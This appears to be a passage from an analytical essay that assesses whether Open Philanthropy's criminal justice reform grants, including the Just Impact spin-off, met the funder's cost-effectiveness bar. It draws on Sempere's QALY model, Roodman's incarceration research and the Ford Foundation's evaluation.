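The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropic organization of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, also spun off its criminal justice reform program in 2021, as the Just Trust. CZI gave it an initial $350 million, according to the *Inside Philanthropy* article *A Criminal Justice Reform Funder Expands its Footprint, State by State*. That is seven times what Open Philanthropy gave Just Impact.

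Inside Philanthropy's *CZI's Justice Reform Spinoff Has Ambitious Goals* notes that each new organization was led by the head of the old program. Ana Zamora had led CZI's criminal justice work and, like Cockburn, had worked at the ACLU. Both organizations also concentrated on states and localities.

The Just Trust consists of a charity and a sister organization that has more freedom to lobby. In March 2022 they announced their first grants, $36.3 million for 25 organizations, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups. That round was more than twice what Just Impact's seed grant provided per year. The Just Trust also invited other funders to work with it, but the $350 million from CZI allowed it to make large grants for years before it needed them, while Open Philanthropy's seed grant gave Cockburn's team a few years to find new backers.

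### Just Impact since 2021

Just Impact combines an advisory firm with a donor-advised fund. A public charity, the National Philanthropic Trust, holds the donors' money and makes grants on their advice. The fund accepts gifts of any size and lets donors remain anonymous, according to InfluenceWatch's *Just Impact Fund*. Cockburn's 2023 biography compares the fund to venture capital because it gives money to new leaders and later gives them more.

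Stamerjohn and colleagues report that Just Impact had raised more than $90 million by 2023, but they do not say whether this includes the seed grant. If it does, about $40 million came from other donors in a year and a half, well above the $11 million a year needed to replace the old budget. If it doesn't, all of the money came from other donors, which is a far better result. Even $90 million from other donors would not bring the seed grant up to the bar at 250x. At 500x it would, and $40 million would come close. Counting all the outside money as new, as these comparisons do, makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

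InfluenceWatch gives a larger figure, crediting the fund with having "advised" on more than $250 million in grants. That figure probably covers Cockburn's work before 2021, because the $150 million she oversaw for Open Philanthropy and the $100 million from other donors add up to $250 million.

After the spin-off, Just Impact kept funding many of the groups that Open Philanthropy had supported. InfluenceWatch's list of Just Impact's major grantees, based on Just Impact's website as of April 2024, includes at least six of them. These include Fair and Just Prosecution, Dignity and Power Now, and Court Watch NOLA, which sends volunteers to observe courts in New Orleans.

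Just Impact's original team did not stay together for long. In the 2022 discussion with Gooen and others, Sempere wrote that he thought Jesse Rothman had already left criminal justice work for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local effective altruism groups. Cockburn, the founder, was still chief executive in April 2024. Aspen Institute's *An Interview with Chloe Cockburn of Just Impact Advisors* presents her as a "field strategist," someone who knows a field well enough to advise several donors on it.

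The seed period ended around May 2025. Robinson and Berger had said that more support might follow, but as of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of criminal justice grants showed only one grant to Just Impact. The entries are undated and the list may be incomplete, so a later grant is possible. There seems to be no public announcement of a renewal, closure or change of leader. Giving Compass' *The Just Impact Fund*, a listing for donors, was still inviting gifts in 2026, but it describes the fund's host with figures from 2021, so it is weak evidence that the fund remains active.

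## Was the money well spent by the funder's own standard?

The spending probably did not meet the 1,000x bar that Open Philanthropy adopted in 2019. The main outside estimate, by Nuño Sempere, is that nationwide criminal justice reform does about a thirtieth as much good per dollar as malaria nets, and the campaign to close Rikers Island a bit less than a third as much. More hopeful assumptions narrow the gap a lot but don't close it. Whether the program beat cash transfers, the old bar, depends mostly on how likely its campaigns were to succeed.

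### Sempere's estimate

Sempere wrote his review for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which develops software for estimates with uncertain inputs. In June 2022 he modeled two campaigns, giving each input as a range he thought was 90% likely to contain the true value.

| Input | Nationwide reform | Closing Rikers |
|---|---|---|
| People in prison or jail | 1.5 to 2.5 million | 5,000 to 10,000 |
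| Reduction in that number | 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% |
| QALYs lost per year inside | 0.2 to 6 | 0.2 to 6 |
| Years by which reform comes sooner | 5 to 50 | 5 to 20 |
| Chance of success | 1% to 10% | 7% to 50% |
| Share of the credit due to the money | 50% to 100% | 50% to 100% |
| Cost | $2 billion to $20 billion | $5 million to $15 million |

Multiplying the first six inputs gives the benefit in QALYs. For nationwide reform, the average benefit is about 990,000 QALYs and the average cost about $8.1 billion, or $8,160 per QALY. (The ranges are skewed, so their averages are not their midpoints. The average chance of success is about 4%.)

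Sempere considered these assumptions optimistic, and the one about the harm of prison certainly is. The assumed harm averages about 1.9 QALYs per year in prison, which is worse than losing a year of life. With the program's own figure of one QALY per year in prison, nationwide reform would cost about $15,000 per QALY.

For comparison, he estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, saves a life for $3,000 to $10,000, and that the person then lives another 30 to 70 years. For GiveDirectly, he used a colleague's estimate that doubling someone's consumption for a year costs about $120 to $960, and counted each doubling as 0.2 to 1.3 QALYs.

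| Option | Cost per QALY | 90% range | Good per dollar, compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide reform | $8,160 | $1,300 to $290,000 | 3% |
| Closing Rikers | $837 | $200 to $19,000 | 29% |
| GiveDirectly | $690 | $160 to $2,700 | 36% |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $245 | $90 to $800 | 100% |

Sempere first estimated that nationwide reform would cost $76,000 per QALY. He had divided cost by benefit in each simulated outcome and then averaged the results. Commenters in the discussion with Gooen pointed out that this was the wrong quantity, because outcomes in which the campaign achieves almost nothing have an extremely high cost per QALY and dominate the average. Suppose a donor makes two grants of $1 million, and one buys 1,000 QALYs while the other buys 10. The costs per QALY are $1,000 and $100,000, which average $50,500. But the donor got 1,010 QALYs for $2 million, or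 about $2,000 each.

On June 22, Sempere added a correction that divided average cost by average benefit. It made nationwide reform look about nine times better and cut the figure for Rikers from $5,000 to $837, but the four options stayed in the same order.

Cockburn estimated her program's cost-effectiveness at 250x, a quarter of that of GiveWell's top charities and close to Sempere's result for the Rikers campaign. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the typical grant resembled that campaign. Sempere thought a large fraction did not, because few grants had such a clear path to a result.

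### How likely was a large reform?

The cost of a nationwide campaign and its chance of success were guesses. Gooen wrote that he wouldn't be too surprised if other smart people came up with fairly different numbers. One commenter, who had volunteered in criminal justice reform and disclosed receiving significant funding from Open Philanthropy, thought that $500 million to $5 billion might buy a 5% to 50% chance of the same reduction. With those numbers, the campaign would cost a quarter as much and be five times as likely to succeed, which divides the cost per QALY by 20, to about $408. That would make it more cost-effective than GiveDirectly and about 60% as cost-effective as bednets.

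The commenter argued that large reductions were clearly possible, mainly because the American incarceration rate had fallen by 20% between 2008 and 2019. Sempere answered that only reductions that would not have happened anyway count. The commenter then tried to allow for this by assuming that advocacy causes half of all policy change, that Open Philanthropy funds a quarter of the advocacy, and that another 20% fall is 50% likely. Multiplying these gives 6.25%. Cutting a prison population of 2 million by 20% for ten years would prevent 4 million years of imprisonment, and 6.25% of that is 250,000 years. At $25 million a year for ten years, each year prevented would cost $1,000. If preventing a year in prison is worth one QALY, this is again about a quarter as good as bednets.

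Sempere also became more optimistic that Rikers would close, and said in the discussion that he would now put the chance of it closing by 2027 at perhaps 20% to 70%. With that change, his model gives about $465 per QALY, which is better than cash but only about half as good as bednets.

Another commenter estimated the cost of policy campaigns for Charity Entrepreneurship, an organization that helps start new charities. The estimates were typically $1 million to $1.5 million for a 10% to 50% chance of changing a policy, so $2 billion or more looked "insanely expensive." Sempere replied that such charities look for cheap, winnable changes, such as higher tobacco taxes in Mongolia. Prisoners are unpopular, and many voters like politicians who are harsh on crime. These are good reasons to expect criminal justice campaigns to cost more, but they don't show whether the cost is 100 or 10,000 times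 higher.

### Would more people commit crimes?

Sempere's main model leaves out the money that states save on prisons, what former prisoners earn, any change in crime, and the harm from a political backlash. In an appendix he added savings of $14,000 to $70,000 per prison-year and a rough estimate of the harm from reoffending. On average, the savings are worth about 0.7 QALYs per prison-year, and the harm from new crimes is about 0.14 QALYs. He also assumed that a reoffender commits one to ten crimes before being caught, but left that number out of his formula. Including it raises the harm to about 0.55 QALYs. The savings still outweigh the harm, and the total benefit rises by 8% to 30%, too little to change the ranking.

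Open Philanthropy had much better evidence on crime than this. At about the time Cockburn arrived, it asked David Roodman to check whether its grantees' reforms might make people less safe. *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017) reviewed about three dozen studies that used randomized experiments or something close to them, such as the chance assignment of defendants to harsh or lenient judges. Roodman reanalyzed the eight studies whose data and code he could obtain or reconstruct. He found significant problems in seven and reinterpreted four in major ways.

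Roodman divided the effect of prison on crime into what happens before, during and after a sentence:

- **Before:** the threat of a longer sentence hardly deters anyone. A study of California's "Three Strikes" law suggested that sentences 10% longer cut crime by 1%, and his reanalysis cast doubt on even that.
- **During:** prison does stop people from committing crimes outside. When California reduced imprisonment for less serious offenses in 2011, each prison-year averted led to about 6.7 more property crimes.
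- **After:** time in prison tends to make people commit more crime once they are out. In Washington, DC, drug defendants who drew judges with longer sentences were at least as likely to be rearrested within four years, although they had spent more of those years locked up.

In four of the five studies that measured how imprisonment affects crime both during the sentence and after release, the increase after release at least canceled out the reduction during the sentence. Roodman's best estimate was therefore that, at typical margins in the United States, imprisoning fewer people has no net effect on crime outside prison.

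Roodman knew that this conclusion was convenient for his employer, so he also made the strongest case he could against it. A critic could accept the original findings of mild deterrence, reject his reanalysis of two studies from Georgia, and conclude that prison reduces crime at all three stages. *Reasonable Doubt* (2017), his summary of the review, estimates that the extra crime from releasing people would then cost $22,000 to $92,000 per prison-year averted. The higher figure comes from surveys of what people would pay to reduce crime, which he distrusted because most Americans don't know how much crime there is near them. He put the benefits of release at $92,000, made up of $50,000 for the prisoner's liberty, plus $26,000 in prison costs and the lost earnings that would be avoided. So in the worst case, letting people out would roughly break even.

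Cockburn said her 250x estimate left a lot out. If crime doesn't change, replacing the program's $50,000 per prison-year with Roodman's $92,000 raises her estimate to at most 460x, still less than half the funding bar. In Roodman's worst case, most or all of the benefit disappears. He reached his $50,000 for liberty by valuing a year of life at $100,000 and a year of freedom at half that. By that reasoning, Open Philanthropy's later decision to value a year of healthy life at $100,000 would not have helped the program.

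Sempere was inclined to "almost completely discount" the review when judging large reforms. The studies mostly cover small changes over a few years, while he expected lighter punishment to make crime more attractive over a generation, as people copy what works. Roodman had conceded part of this, saying that if a little less prison has no effect on crime, prison should shrink, but we don't know how far. The objection matters more for cuts of 25% to 75%, like those in Sempere's model, than for smaller reforms.

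Sempere's argument about incentives is plausible, but he had little evidence for it. He cited rising crime in San Francisco under a lenient prosecutor, but after a commenter challenged the data, he added a note that this might be wrong. The same commenter said that common sense also supports the opposite conclusion, since a prison record makes it harder to earn an honest living.

### A movement, or a partisan one?

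A former member of Cockburn's team, who had worked with it for about four months, defended the program in the discussion with Gooen as an investment in a movement. By this account, the field barely existed in 2015, but by 2021 it had sympathetic officials across the country and hundreds of millions of dollars from other major funders. The former member argued that both parties had helped drive up incarceration since the 1970s, so the right coalition might bring it down just as quickly, and that it was too early to judge the consequences.

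It is fair to count movement-building as well as the reforms won so far, but a movement has to last to be worth the money. *Funding for Criminal Justice Reform*, an article based on a database of grants, reports that funding commitments to the field peaked in 2019 and then mostly fell.

The volunteer who had offered more hopeful odds thought the program had made the movement politically weaker. Open Philanthropy originally wanted to reduce both incarceration and crime, but reducing crime never seemed to become a main goal. Giving political power to current and former prisoners had been central to Cockburn's strategy, and in retrospect the volunteer also doubted that this was enough to win.

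Another commenter objected that many grantees were simply left-wing pressure groups. Color of Change, a racial justice organization, also campaigned on net neutrality and on diversity in Hollywood, and listed "dismantling right-wing and white nationalist infrastructure/support" among its aims. Mijente, a Latino group that received $255,000, wanted to mobilize voters against Donald Trump.

A member of Open Philanthropy's grants team, writing unofficially, replied that the funder can legally restrict how a group uses a grant. The $2.5 million for Color of Change, for example, was only for work on prosecutors and for advocacy around the film *Just Mercy*. The staff member conceded that money is fungible, since a group that receives a restricted grant can move its other money elsewhere. One commenter thought money is almost completely fungible in large organizations with many projects.

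That is probably too strong for this grant, which by Sempere's account was half of Color of Change's budget for a year. A group can only divert money it would otherwise have spent on the same work. But restrictions are a weak defense of the program as a whole, because Cockburn preferred to give general support. Another commenter offered a better defense, that a funder should care about what a group gets done and not whether it agrees with the group. The commenter added that the program had also funded conservatives.

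Sempere suggested that politics might also explain why Open Philanthropy chose the cause. Moskovitz and Tuna's progressive views may have influenced the decision, or Open Philanthropy may have wanted a conventional cause to make its portfolio look less strange. He labeled all of this speculation. When he asked Open Philanthropy's staff, they favored three other explanations: early cost-effectiveness estimates, the value of learning, and the chance to influence where other people directed their money and attention.

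The documents from 2014 fit the staff's account better. Karnofsky chose the cause because he saw a political opportunity for reform, and a commenter recalled that the conservative Koch network had recently taken it up. Another commenter found this hard to reconcile with the choice of grantees, who were unlikely to broker a bipartisan deal. But Open Philanthropy picked the cause before it hired Cockburn, and she had her own reasons for funding organizers. The funders' politics may have made the cause more appealing, but neither Sempere nor the commenters produced direct evidence that politics determined the choice.

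### What the campaigns achieved

Open Philanthropy has not published an evaluation of the program's results, so the best available comparison is an evaluation the Ford Foundation commissioned of its own grants (Ford Foundation 2021). Ford spent $47 million on 50 grantees between 2016 and 2020, about a third of what Open Philanthropy gave to groups other than Just Impact. Ford supported similar work, including organizing by former prisoners. The evaluators interviewed 33 people, read grant reports and collected data on incarceration.

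Between 2016 and 2020, the number of people in jail fell by 46% in New Orleans and by 54% in New York City (from 9,614 to 4,471), far more than Ford's target of 25%. Releases during the pandemic account for some of this, but jail populations elsewhere were falling before the pandemic. The MacArthur Foundation's *$18 Million in Grants to Rethink Local Justice Systems* reports a significant decline from 2016 to 2019 across the places in the foundation's own reform program.

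Results for state prisons were weaker. Ford wanted a 15% reduction, but none of its priority states had achieved this by 2019. Prison populations fell by 14.2% in New York, 11.4% in Louisiana, 7.5% in Michigan and 6.1% in California, but by only 3.5% in Ohio, 1.4% in Oregon and 0.4% in Colorado. The national fall was 5.1%, larger than in three of the seven states.

The evaluators warned that they often could not separate Ford's contribution from that of other funders. Open Philanthropy's contribution is also hard to separate, but the New York figures show how much credit it would need. It gave about $5 million to the campaign to close Rikers. At the program's value of $100,000 per jail-year, a 1,000x return would require averting 50,000 jail-years. New York's jails held about 5,100 fewer people in 2020 than in 2016. Even if that reduction lasted ten years, Open Philanthropy would need credit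 for nearly all of it. A 100x return would require credit for about a tenth, which seems plausible for an early backer of a campaign that persuaded the city council to approve closure in 2019.

Ten years is a long time to expect a reform to last. After news reports about people being rearrested, New York partly rolled back its law limiting cash bail. Ohio's voters rejected a sentencing measure in 2018, and Oklahoma's rejected another in 2020. Some of the people Ford's evaluators interviewed feared that opponents would use the recent rise in violent crime to undo more reforms, and that prosecutors' offices would resist change even under reformers. That resistance is a particular worry for a program that focused on prosecutors. If backlash gives a campaign a 25% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, its expected benefit falls by half.

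The evaluation partly supports Cockburn's emphasis on organizing. Grassroots groups drove the plans to close Rikers and the Men's Central Jail in Los Angeles. In Louisiana and Michigan, however, reform came mainly from policy experts who worked with Republicans and business leaders and talked about saving taxpayers' money.

### What Open Philanthropy learned

Some of the program's value may lie in lessons that improve Open Philanthropy's grants to other causes. Sempere guessed that Cockburn and her colleagues had learned more from the work than Open Philanthropy had as an institution, and that the lessons had not carried over to fields such as pandemic prevention. Open Philanthropy disagreed in its reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that six years with Cockburn had taught it a lot about funding policy and advocacy, which it expected to use in other areas. It said she was also a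 major reason it began to give more weight to the quality of a group's leaders. It acknowledged that it might have learned these things anyway.

At 250x, the roughly $200 million that Open Philanthropy spent on criminal justice did as much good as $50 million at the 1,000x bar. Early lessons from a first program officer could well be valuable, but to make up for the other $150 million, they would have to make, for example, $1.5 billion of later grants 10% better. Open Philanthropy moves enough money for that to be possible, but in its reply it did not point to any later grant that had turned out better because of them.
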